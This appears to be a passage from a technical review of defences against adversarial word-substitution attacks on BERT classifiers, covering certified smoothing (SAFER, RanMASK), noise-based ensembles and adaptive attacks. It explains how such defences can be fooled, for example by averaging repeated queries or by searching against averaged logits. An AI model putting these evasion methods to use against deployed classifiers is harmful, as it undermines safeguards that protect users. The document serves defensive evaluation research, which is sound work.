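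The distance between words is a more useful comparison. Hadfield found that BERT's embeddings share a common component, and that without it their average length is 1.18. Two unrelated words should therefore be about $d = 1.7$ apart. For someone who sees one noisy copy and has to guess which of the two words it came from, the best possible accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 54% for MNLI and 64% for IMDB, where guessing at random gives 50%. Near-synonyms are probably closer together and even harder to tell apart.

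The sizes of the vectors suggest that FIVE works roughly by replacing the most important word with random noise, but nobody has tested this. Mein and colleagues describe FIVE as averaging over a word's neighbourhood, but with this much noise the copies are far from the word and all its neighbours. They also don't specify that the standard deviation applies to each number in the noise vector. If it described the length of the whole vector, the noise would be about six times as long as an average embedding on MNLI and 1.6 times as long on IMDB, and much more of the word could remain.

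Deletion would explain some of the results. Losing the most important word should do more harm in an eight-word hypothesis than in a long review, and FIVE's accuracy on unaltered text was 8.6 points below the original BERT's on MNLI but only 2.2 points below on IMDB. This is weak support, because the noise was also smaller on IMDB. Deletion would also help against attacks that rely mainly on one substituted word, such as "additive".

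If FIVE does work this way, its success is little evidence of whether BERT is nonlinear in the sense that matters for word swaps, because deleting a harmful substitute also improves the score of a linear word-count model. A simple control would be to delete the most important word and classify the text once, without noise or averaging.

### Noise as an obstacle to the search

Mein and colleagues suspect that FIVE resists live attacks because its randomness makes it a "moving target". Random variation can hide the score differences that guide TextFooler's search. If deleting a word lowers the correct label's score by 0.05, but the score varies by 0.1 from one query to the next, the attacker will often rank the words wrongly.

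Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, show how effective this can be without averaging. Their defence, AdvFooler, adds a little noise to every layer of BERT and runs the text through once. They choose the amount of noise so that accuracy on unaltered text falls by no more than about one percentage point. On IMDB, AdvFooler raised accuracy after a live TextFooler attack from 11.9% to 49.1%, and raised the attack's average number of queries from 439 to 2,759. In one news item, the noise made "Yesterday" look more important than "Airlines", the word that mattered most to the classifier without noise.

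AdvFooler's gain on IMDB is about as large as FIVE's on MNLI, so disturbing the search could in principle explain all of FIVE's improvement under live attack. Unlike with AdvFooler, though, TextFooler made about as many queries against FIVE as against the original BERT. That may mean FIVE works in another way, or only that an MNLI hypothesis has few words to try.

Randomness can also make a defence look worse than it is. TextFooler stops at the first version of a text that gets a wrong label, even if the classifier would label that version correctly on the next attempt. In a separate test with an attack that has access only to the classifier's labels, Hoang and colleagues accounted for this by classifying each apparently successful text five times and taking the most common label. Mein and colleagues describe no such check, so some of the successes against FIVE may have been due to chance.

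An attacker who knows about the noise can send each text several times and average the scores. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this would approximately recover each word's original importance, but they did not test it. Averaging 100 repetitions reduces the random variation by a factor of ten. TextFooler needed about 80 queries per MNLI pair against an undefended BERT, so repeating each query 100 times would take about 8,000 queries. That is a large number, but feasible for an attacker with unrestricted access. Mein and colleagues did not test an adapted attack either, so FIVE's 46.3% is its accuracy against an attacker who does not try to average out the noise.

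## Voting over altered copies of the input

FuSE and FIVE classify about a dozen altered copies of a text. With thousands of copies, made by a fixed random rule, a majority vote can come with a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the prediction. Researchers call this method randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; p_c(x), \qquad p_c(x) = P\big(f(\text{random copy of } x) = c\big)$$

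where $f$ is an ordinary classifier, such as a fine-tuned BERT, and $p_c(x)$ is the share of all possible copies to which $f$ gives the label $c$. If an attacker's change leaves most of the possible copies as they were, it can't move many votes.

### Random synonyms

In *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), the attacker may replace any word with a synonym from a fixed table, which pairs words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The defence makes each copy by replacing every word with a random member of a larger set, which contains up to 100 of the nearest words connected to the original word by chains of synonyms.

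Suppose the sets for a word and for its worst synonym have 95 of their 100 members in common. Swapping the two then changes at most 5% of the votes. If the attacker swaps two such words, at least 0.95², or about 90%, of the copies are unaffected. In general, no label's share can change by more than

$$q = 1 - \prod_{j} q_j$$

where $q_j$ is the overlap for the $j$th word that the attacker may swap. The correct label could lose $q$ and its closest rival could gain $q$, so SAFER certifies a prediction if the correct label leads by more than $2q$. With two labels, the correct one needs a share above $0.5 + q$, or about 0.60 in the example.

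A long review could contain dozens of such words, and the product would soon become small. But if chains of synonyms connect a word to fewer than 100 others, SAFER uses the whole group as that word's set. Every member of the group then has the same set, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. The size limit therefore matters a great deal, as Ye and colleagues found with a convolutional network on IMDB.

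| Maximum set size | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered reviews | 88.47% | 88.48% | 88.09% | 84.83% | 67.54% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.58% | 77.32% | 81.16% | 79.98% | 65.13% |

Certified accuracy is the share of reviews that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certificate holds. Small sets of substitute words overlap too little, while very large ones include words so different in meaning from the originals that the copies no longer mean the same as the review.

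With BERT, SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.35%, even with the attacker allowed to swap every word in the review. An undefended BERT scored 91% on unaltered reviews and 20.1% after a TextFooler attack. The certificate covers every combination of swaps from the table, including those that no search would find, but no swaps from outside it. TextFooler can make such swaps because it normally accepts words with a similarity as low as 0.7.

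### Random masking

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that a defender seldom knows which synonyms an attacker will use. Their defence, RanMASK, replaces randomly chosen words with BERT's mask marker instead of with synonyms. They fine-tune the classifier on masked texts so that it can classify texts with words missing.

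Suppose a text has $h$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and the attacker changes $d$. A changed word can affect only the copies that keep it. There are $\binom{h}{k}$ ways to choose the words to keep, and $\binom{h-d}{k}$ of them avoid every changed word. Those copies are the same before and after the attack, so the share of copies that the attack can affect is

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

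If a text has 20 words, each copy keeps two of them, and the attacker changes two, there are 190 possible copies, and 153 of them contain neither changed word. The attack can affect only the other 37, or 19.5%. If the correct label had more than 69.5% of the votes before the attack, it still has more than half afterwards.

RanMASK's theorem gives a tighter limit:

$$p_c(x) - p_c(x') \le \beta\Delta$$

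Here $x'$ is the altered text, and $\beta$ is the share of the affected copies that had the label $c$ before the attack. The attack can't remove correct votes from copies the classifier already got wrong. If $\beta$ were 0.8 in the example, the correct label could lose at most 15.6% of the votes, so it would need only 65.6% before the attack.

The theorem is sound, but $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimate $\beta$ for randomly chosen words, find it very close to $p_c(x)$, and use $p_c(x)$ in its place, but an attacker doesn't choose words at random. Suppose the classifier gets 124 of the 190 copies right, including all 37 that contain at least one of two strongly positive words. The correct label has 65.3% of the votes, and the approximate test certifies the prediction because 0.653 − 0.653 × 0.195 = 0.526, which exceeds 0.5. But if the attacker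 replaces those two words and all 37 copies flip, only 87 correct votes remain, or 45.8%. Setting $\beta = 1$, which gives the threshold of 69.5%, is safe whichever words the attacker chooses.

The published results also seem to be one word too high. Zeng and colleagues report that RanMASK, built on RoBERTa, can certify more than half of AG News items against any change of five words, and more than half of SST-2 sentences against any change of two. They report one word for SST-2 with 20% of the words masked, but no certificate is possible at that rate, because a changed word remains in about 80% of the copies and the unaffected copies can't form a majority. The results are probably too high because the printed procedure returns the first number of words that fails the test instead of the last that passes. If so, the correct figures are at most four words for AG News and one for SST-2, and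 replacing $\beta$ with 1 could lower them further.

RanMASK has to mask more than half of the text to certify a prediction against even one changed word. On AG News, accuracy on unaltered items fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words masked to 91.1% with 90% masked. On SST-2, it fell from 92.4% with 30% masked to 83.3% with 70% masked.

### Accuracy under attack

Zeng and colleagues also attacked RanMASK directly, using 100 copies for each classification. They tested both a majority vote and an average of the logits. The next table gives their results for RoBERTa. The accuracy on unaltered texts comes from the TextFooler runs.

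| Data | Defence | Unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | none | 91.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| IMDB | 30% masked, averaged logits | 93.0% | 23.5% | 22.0% |
| IMDB | 30% masked, vote | 93.0% | 18.0% | 17.0% |
| SST-2 | none | 94.3% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| SST-2 | 30% masked, averaged logits | 92.9% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| SST-2 | 30% masked, vote | 92.7% | 12.9% | 11.4% |
| SNLI | none | 91.0% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
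| SNLI | 15% masked, averaged logits | 89.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| SNLI | 15% masked, vote | 87.0% | 21.5% | 5.8% |

None of these settings masks enough words to certify robustness to even one changed word, so the improvements on sentiment and entailment are purely empirical, and most are modest. On SST-2, Zeng and colleagues raised accuracy under TextFooler to 23.4% by masking words more often if a language model assigns them a low probability. The certificate doesn't apply to this version at any masking rate, because changing a word also changes which words are likely to be masked.

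They compared RanMASK with SAFER on AG News, using BERT for both. The table gives accuracy after a TextFooler attack. Without a defence, BERT's accuracy was 5.6%.

| Defence | Averaged logits | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 26.1% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 13.2% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 47.3% | 51.9% |

With 5% of the words masked, any given changed word remains in nearly all the copies, yet voting raises accuracy to 68.6%. Zeng and colleagues explain that the copies are so similar that they almost always vote the same way. A single swap therefore changes few or no votes, and TextFooler can't identify promising swaps. Averaging the copies' logits instead exposes small shifts, and most of the protection disappears. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging logits when comparing defences, even though a deployed system might do better with a vote. The certificates, however,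 apply only to votes, because a few copies with extreme logits can outweigh all the others in an average.

### Why short hypotheses are harder

Voting over masked copies works less well for an eight-word hypothesis than for a long review, because each copy keeps so few words. If each copy keeps two of the eight words, one changed word affects 25% of the copies. Copies of a 215-word review that keep 53 words give about the same protection. A classifier can often recognise a favourable review from 53 random words, but "need" and "something" give it almost no evidence of whether "I need a way to add something extra" follows from its premise. If the attacker may change only the hypothesis, the defender can leave the premise unmasked, but each copy still lacks six of the hypothesis's eight words.

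Entailment also conflicts with the masking certificate in principle, because the certificate covers replacement by any word. In Jin and colleagues' example, changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis turns an entailment into a neutral pair. A certificate against any one-word change would guarantee that the classifier still predicts "entailment" for the changed pair, which is wrong. Whenever changing one word changes the correct label, a classifier that labels both versions correctly can't have such a certificate for either.

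The same is true of a review whose sentiment depends on a single word, such as Zeng and colleagues' example of a text in which only "love" is positive. With more than half of the words masked, most copies don't contain "love", so most votes are based on text with little evidence of the sentiment. Long texts help only if they repeat the evidence. On AG News, where longer items tend to contain more topic words, RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.4% for items of 11 to 20 words to 66.3% for those of more than 50. On SST-2, accuracy did not rise with length, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to longer sentences having few additional sentiment words.

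SAFER avoids most of this conflict because it requires the same answer only when words are replaced with synonyms from its table. But Ye and colleagues tested it only on review datasets, and entailment would need a stricter table that excludes pairs such as "kid" and "girl".

### Defences without certificates

Other defences average over altered copies without trying to prove anything. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, replace each word's embedding with a random mixture of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms:

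$$\nu(x_i) = \sum_j \beta_j\, e(x_j), \qquad \beta_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \beta_j = 1$$

The weights $\beta_j$ come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions. Depending on the distribution's setting, a draw puts nearly all the weight on one synonym or spreads it almost equally among them. When classifying a text, the program draws several versions of it this way and averages the predicted probabilities, counting confident predictions more heavily.

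If an attacker has already replaced a word, the mixtures will use the replacement's synonyms, some of which may not be synonyms of the original. Zhou and colleagues therefore train the classifier on mixtures that also include synonyms of synonyms. During training, they also search for the most damaging mixtures. They argue that this training moves the embeddings of related words closer together, and report that random synonym replacement without these measures works poorly.

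*Rebuild and Ensemble* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) masks random words or inserts extra mask markers, and has BERT fill the gaps. It then classifies 16 rebuilt texts and averages the probabilities. In one example, an attack changes "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend", and some of the rebuilt texts read "so recommend" or "highly fancy" instead. These phrases are poor English, but they remove most of the harmful word's effect.

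*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) runs the text through BERT once, makes ten noisy copies of the resulting vectors, and passes the copies through a small extra layer trained to predict and remove noise. The classification head then receives the average of the cleaned vectors. The version in the table below starts from a BERT trained with FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training that adds harmful noise to the word embeddings during fine-tuning.

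| Study | Data | Classifier | Unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild and Ensemble | IMDB | BERT | 94.1% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Rebuild and Ensemble | IMDB | with the defence | 93.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% |
| DiffuseDef | IMDB | BERT | 93.3% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| DiffuseDef | IMDB | FreeLB++ alone | 94.3% | 44.2% | 40.6% |
| DiffuseDef | IMDB | with the defence | 94.4% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
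| DiffuseDef | QNLI | BERT | 90.8% | 21.5% | 13.3% |
| DiffuseDef | QNLI | FreeLB++ alone | 90.3% | 45.6% | 30.5% |
| DiffuseDef | QNLI | with the defence | 90.3% | 66.7% | 64.4% |

In QNLI, a task related to entailment, the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. DiffuseDef also helps on QNLI, but its accuracy under attack is about 15 to 20 points lower than on IMDB.

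The two studies used different attack settings, so their results aren't directly comparable. For example, limiting TextFooler to 12 candidates per word instead of 50 raised Rebuild and Ensemble's score on IMDB from 51.0% to 81.5%.

DiffuseDef is much weaker against attackers with full access to the model. On IMDB, its accuracy was 50.3% against T-PGD and 28.2% against SemAttack, both attacks of this kind. An undefended BERT scored 3.0% and 1.3%, so the defence still helps. But the drop from above 80% suggests that part of its strength against TextFooler comes from making the attack's search harder.

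### What averaging adds to training

Both defences combine averaging with special training. Removing one component at a time shows how much each contributes. The results below are for TextFooler, and those from Rebuild and Ensemble use 12 candidates per word.

| Defence and data | Version | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild and Ensemble, IMDB | complete | 82.0% |
| | one rebuilt copy | 42.0% |
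| | undefended BERT | 20.0% |
| DiffuseDef, AG News | complete | 84.5% |
| | no adversarial training | 80.3% |
| | no averaging | 64.2% |
| | no noise removal | 57.1% |
| | FreeLB++ alone | 54.7% |
| | undefended BERT | 10.2% |

In Rebuild and Ensemble, averaging adds 40 points to the accuracy achieved with training and a single rebuilt copy, though this test used only 100 reviews. Removing the averaging from DiffuseDef lowers accuracy by about 20 points, compared with only 4 for removing adversarial training. Adversarial training alone (FreeLB++) raises BERT's accuracy from 10.2% to 54.7%, but the other components achieve much of the same improvement without it.

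These comparisons probably overstate how much averaging corrects the classifier's mistakes. As with FIVE, some attacks on a single random copy may succeed by chance. If 5% of the draws give a wrong label, 100 queries have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one wrong label. Averaging makes these chance successes rare, even if it doesn't change which label is most likely. A fairer control would check each successful text several times, as Hoang and colleagues did in one of their tests.

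Averaging also depends on the fine-tuning, since rebuilding the input helped little when Li, Song and colleagues filled the gaps with an ordinary pre-trained BERT. Increasing the number of copies from 16 to 64 brought no further improvement. They suspect that a larger ensemble produces smoother scores, which make the attacker's search easier.

### Larger models and insertions

The masking certificate needs only a classifier's output labels, so it also applies to large language models. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) uses RanMASK's condition and allows the attacker to replace up to a fixed percentage of the words with any others. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with similar ones before the model votes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more general version that makes the copies with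 a diffusion model's noise process, such as random masking or replacement. All three aim to prove that the correct label keeps its lead after every allowed change.

Masking compares two texts position by position, so inserting one word at the start counts as changing nearly every word. *AdaptDel* (2025) instead certifies a maximum edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. It makes copies by deleting words at random. If the program deletes each word with probability 0.9, an inserted word survives in only 10% of the copies. The other 90% are distributed exactly like copies of the original. After $r$ edits, the share of any label can change by at most

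$$1 - 0.9^{\,r}$$

For three edits this is 0.271, so a correct label with more than 77.1% of the votes is safe.

A deletion rate of 0.9 leaves about 21 words of an average IMDB review, but it would leave nothing of an eight-word hypothesis in 43% of the copies. This is a good reason to adapt the rate to the input, as *AdaptDel* does. Adapting the rate doesn't remove the conflict with entailment, though, because a certificate for arbitrary edits would also cover changing "kid" to "girl" or inserting "not".

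Some recent defences use only a few copies and offer no proof of robustness. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) takes a vote over a paraphrase, a summary and a back-translation of the text, and reports that voting can improve accuracy on unaltered texts. Chai and colleagues' harmful-content detector also combines rephrasings with several classifiers.

### The cost of the copies

Certificates need many copies because running the classifier on every possible copy is infeasible. The program has to estimate the correct label's share from a sample and allow for sampling error. In the earlier example, the threshold was 69.5%. Suppose 72% of the sampled copies get the correct label. With 5,000 copies, we can be 95% confident that the true share is above about 71%, which clears the threshold. With 100 copies, the lower limit is only about 64%, so the certificate fails.

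SAFER uses 5,000 copies per certificate and accepts a 1% risk of certifying a text wrongly. RanMASK uses 1,000 copies to choose a label and another 5,000 to certify it, and accepts a 5% risk. Predicting without a certificate takes less computation, but Rebuild and Ensemble still needs 16 runs to fill the gaps and 16 to classify the results.

Li, Zhou and colleagues estimated the computation needed to classify a text of 256 tokens. One run of BERT takes 46 billion operations, and RanMASK and SAFER each take 459 billion with ten copies. DiffuseDef's copies share a single run of BERT, so it takes 267 billion with five noise-removal steps, or 96 billion with one. At 46 billion operations per copy, a certificate from 5,000 copies would take about 230 trillion.

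### Certificates and the MNIST result

The twelve-network experiment tested a model ensemble, whose members mostly made the same mistakes. SAFER and RanMASK are input ensembles, which vote over altered copies of the input. Their certificates require only that an attack leave most of the copies unaffected, so they don't depend on models disagreeing.

The proofs also make no assumption about the classifier, so they hold for logistic regression as well as for BERT. Like FuSE, SAFER can protect a linear word-count model. If "fun" and the attacker's replacement belong to the same synonym group, both contribute the group's average weight across SAFER's copies, so the swap has no effect. With masking, a word can influence only the copies that keep it, however extreme its weight. A certified BERT classifier is therefore not evidence that BERT is less linear than the MNIST networks.

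The limits on the attacker also differ. A masking certificate covers an attacker who changes a few words in any way, whereas the MNIST attack changed almost every pixel by a limited amount. If the attacker may change every position, every copy that keeps any of the input contains a change, so $\Delta = 1$ and the bound guarantees nothing. Zeng and colleagues adapted RanMASK from an image defence that keeps a random selection of pixels and protects against an attacker who can alter only a few.

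## Testing an ensemble defence

A certificate covers every attack within its limits. Defences without one are supported only by test results, which depend on how good the attack was. Jin and colleagues designed TextFooler to attack a single classifier that always gives the same text the same scores. Adding randomness or replacing scores with votes can disrupt TextFooler's search even if the defended system has just as many adversarial examples as before.

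### Adapted attacks on image ensembles

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish a static adversary, who does not know about the defence, from an adaptive one, who does and tailors the attack to it. They ran adaptive attacks on three defences for image classifiers, each of which combines several weaker defences.

One was feature squeezing, which classifies an image together with a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours, and rejects the image if the predicted probabilities differ too much. Against static attacks, it had distinguished altered images from unaltered ones with 99.74% accuracy. The adaptive attack succeeded against it on every MNIST digit tried. The changes had an average length of 4.76, compared with 1.38 for an undefended network and 3.86 for colour reduction alone.

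Another defence was a vote among one general classifier and many specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. Since a vote has no useful gradient, He and colleagues attacked the members' own scores, minimising

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\sum_j J\big(F_j(x'), y^*\big)$$

where $y^*$ is the wrong label they wanted, $F_j$ is a member that can predict it, and $J$ is a penalty for not predicting it. For every digit, they found an image that made all these members agree on the wrong label. The changes were 81% larger than for a single network but still small.

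The last defence combined three detectors of adversarial images on CIFAR-10. Images made to evade one detector also evaded another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair. Evading all three took a change of length 0.18, compared with 0.11 for an undefended network. The combination was therefore not hard to attack, even though transfer between some of the detectors was low.

The same caution applies to defences that train networks so that attacks transfer less between them. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of MNIST networks to have perpendicular gradients. The median transfer rate was about 17%, compared with 92% for pairs with parallel gradients. But a transfer rate doesn't measure how often an attack on both networks together would succeed.

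### Randomised defences

If a defence transforms its input at random, a single gradient describes only one random draw. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used a method called expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

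Here each $t_i$ is one random transformation. This was one of several techniques that they applied to nine defences from a 2018 conference, all said to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on hiding useful gradients, through randomness or other means. Under the new attacks, four of the seven had an accuracy of 0%, and the others had 5%, 9% and 55%. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, did not hide their gradients and had accuracies of 47% and 15%.

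Adam and colleagues point out a similar gap in the tests of MagNet, which passes each image through an autoencoder chosen at random from a set of eight. MagNet reached 80% accuracy against an attack trained on one of the eight, but the tests did not include an attack that averages over all of them. Adam and colleagues expect that such an attack would take little extra computation.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of hidden gradients. One is that an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access. Another is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass all of these checks and still appear robust because its gradients are hidden.

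### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The more recent *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combines an input ensemble with several classifiers. It stacks noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and feeds them to one network. Separate classifiers take the outputs of the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their logits.

CrossMax is meant to stop one badly fooled member from dominating the average. It subtracts each member's highest logit from all of that member's logits. Then, for each label, it finds the highest resulting value across the members and subtracts it from all of that label's values. Finally, it takes each label's median across the members, or the $k$th highest value when the members are layers of one network.

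Suppose two members score the correct label 0.5 above its rival and a third scores it 4 below. After the subtractions, the correct label has the values 0, 0 and −4, and its rival has −0.5, −0.5 and 0. The medians are 0 and −0.5, so the correct label wins, whereas averaging would pick the rival.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported an accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 8/255. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked it on 100 images from each dataset. The rows marked "+" add one change at a time to an attack that takes many small gradient steps.

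| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Many small gradient steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + search against averaged logits instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + average over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adapted attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Of the three changes marked "+", replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the search made the biggest difference on both datasets. The attacker then tested the resulting images on the full defence, including CrossMax, which had made adversarial examples hard to find but had not removed them.

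This also casts doubt on another result from the original paper, in which ten separately trained CIFAR-10 networks were 17 times as accurate under attack when combined with CrossMax as with ordinary ensembling. Both attacks in that test searched for adversarial examples against CrossMax itself.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack on a modified model built so that every image had a nearby adversarial example. The attack found only 60% of them. A similar check would be easy on text. One could put a linear word-count classifier inside the defence, calculate the most damaging word swaps exactly, and see whether the attack finds them.

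The first version of the re-evaluation reported near-zero accuracy, but its attack mistakenly applied the 8/255 limit to each round's change from the previous round's output instead of the total change from the original image. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the total change could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table above gives their corrected results.

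Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under his own adapted attack. This doesn't contradict the 13.6% result, because the models differ. Both accuracies are far below the original 48%.

He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of possible labels, and they mostly chose the same labels as the model, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. Two images are little evidence of how often this happens, but text has the same problem when a swap changes the correct label.

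In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) conclude that most image ensembles remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. However, they found that ensembles whose members learn different groupings of the classes resist these attacks better than ordinary ensembles.

### How randomness misleads a search

Word-substitution attacks usually use scores rather than gradients, but noise affects them in much the same way. Suppose a defence's scores vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.10$ from one query to the next, and a swap lowers the correct label's average score by $d = 0.02$. If the attacker queries the defence once with the swap and once without it, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.14. The attacker then sees a lower score for the swapped text only about 56% of the time,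 compared with 50% if the swap had no effect.

The mean of $n$ queries has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 0.01 for 100 queries. With 100 queries for each version, the attacker recognises the swap as harmful about 92% of the time. Making the drop twice the standard error of the difference takes $2(2\sigma/d)^2 = 200$ queries per version.

Choosing among many candidates is harder still. If an attacker tries 50 swaps once each and none has any effect, the lowest score will typically be about 0.22 below the average by chance. That is eleven times the real effect of the harmful swap, so TextFooler would often pick a useless replacement.

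A robustness figure therefore means little without its query budget. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) allows 50 queries per word of text, or 2,200 for an average AG News item of 44 words. TextFooler made about 317 queries per item against an undefended BERT, so an attacker could make each query about seven times within the limit. In the example above, seven repetitions give a standard error of 0.04, still twice the drop.

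Repeating a query helps an attacker only if the defence makes new random draws each time. If it always makes the same draws for the same text, an attacker with a copy of the model can still average over other draws.

Using more copies doesn't always help the defender either. Suppose there are two labels and each random copy of an altered text gets the correct one with probability 0.4. A majority vote over 51 copies is then right only about 7% of the time. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) reports this pattern on CIFAR-10, where combining 50 noisy runs was about 8 percentage points more accurate than one run under weak attacks but less accurate under strong ones.

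### Attacking a vote on text

Voting can also hide the damage from single word swaps, as in the tests of RanMASK. Repeated queries reveal that damage only if some of the queries draw copies of the text whose labels change.

Li and colleagues note a lack of effective attacks on voting ensembles. On AG News under TextFooler, they report 78.6% accuracy for SAFER with voting and 31.8% with averaged logits. The RanMASK paper, which has some of the same authors, also gives 78.6% for SAFER with voting.

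The 31.8% figure is for a defence that averages logits, so it doesn't show how well a vote withstands an adapted attack. To test the vote, an attacker would use the averaged logits to search for adversarial texts and then submit those texts to the voting system, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax. Some texts that fool the average would fail against the vote, so the vote's accuracy could be anywhere between the two figures, or below both if the attacker kept searching after fooling the average.

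Few studies of text have tested a randomised or voting defence with an attack designed around it. Neither Mein and colleagues nor Hoang and colleagues tried averaging out the noise in their own defences. The closest evidence is that DiffuseDef did much worse against attacks with full access to the model than against TextFooler. Those attacks were not specific to DiffuseDef, so an attack adapted to it might succeed more often.

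### Benchmarks of text defences

Li and colleagues compared ten existing defences and one of their own under the same rules. An attack could change up to 30% of the words on AG News or 10% on IMDB, choosing from at most 50 candidates per word. The altered text had to have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. Every input ensemble averaged its logits, and no defence had access to the attacker's synonym table. The results table covers BERT on 1,000 items from each dataset.

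| Data | Defence | Unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | none | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| AG News | SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% |
| AG News | RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% |
| AG News | FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% |
| IMDB | none | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| IMDB | SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| IMDB | RanMASK | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

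FreeLB++, the adversarial training method that Li and colleagues propose, beats both input ensembles under TextFooler and needs only one run of BERT per text. Under BERT-Attack, RanMASK does better than FreeLB++ on AG News, and SAFER is so close to FreeLB++ on IMDB that the difference could be due to chance.

The ranking depends on averaging the logits. With a vote, SAFER's 78.6% accuracy on AG News would put it 27 points ahead of FreeLB++ instead of 20 points behind. The ranking also depends on what the defender knows. When SAFER used the attacker's synonym table, its accuracy with averaged logits rose from 31.8% to 46.6%.

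This benchmark has no entailment task. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) includes one, SciTail, but tests no input ensembles or voting defences. So neither benchmark shows whether input ensembles or adversarial training works better on entailment.

Wang and Lin attack whole test sets using the TextAttack library's default settings, and add no limits of their own on changed words, similarity or queries. The next table gives BERT's accuracy after the TextFooler attack. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are forms of adversarial training. Wang and Lin's own method, TTSO++, instead divides the logits by a large number, the temperature, during training.

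| Defence | SST-2 | MR | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.6% | 3.9% | 44.5% |
| PGD | 8.7% | 12.9% | 50.2% |
| FreeLB | 8.6% | 6.7% | 47.0% |
| TAVAT | 10.7% | 8.3% | 52.2% |
| TTSO++ | 43.3% | 38.1% | 54.5% |

Adversarial training adds little on sentiment here and only slightly more on entailment. TTSO++ does far better on sentiment, but methods that change a model's confidence need an adapted test too. Wang and Lin note that extreme confidence can create an "illusion of robustness". If the correct label's logit leads by 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1, and a swap that reduces the lead to 18 appears to have no effect. If the attacker first divides the logits by ten, the same swap lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.86. Results for a method like TTSO++ are therefore more convincing if the attacker can rescale the logits.

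### What a fair test reports

A fair test of an ensemble of BERT classifiers would report:

- **Retrained baseline.** The same tests on an undefended BERT that the researchers fine-tuned again with a new random seed. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of changing the model for the effect of the ensemble.
- **Pre-made text and live attacks.** Accuracy on both, with the same limits on the attacker for every system.
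- **An attack on the whole ensemble.** The search should use the combined scores of all the members or copies, even if the deployed system reveals only a vote. The researchers then submit the resulting texts to the real system. The twelve-network experiment on MNIST included an attack on the whole ensemble.
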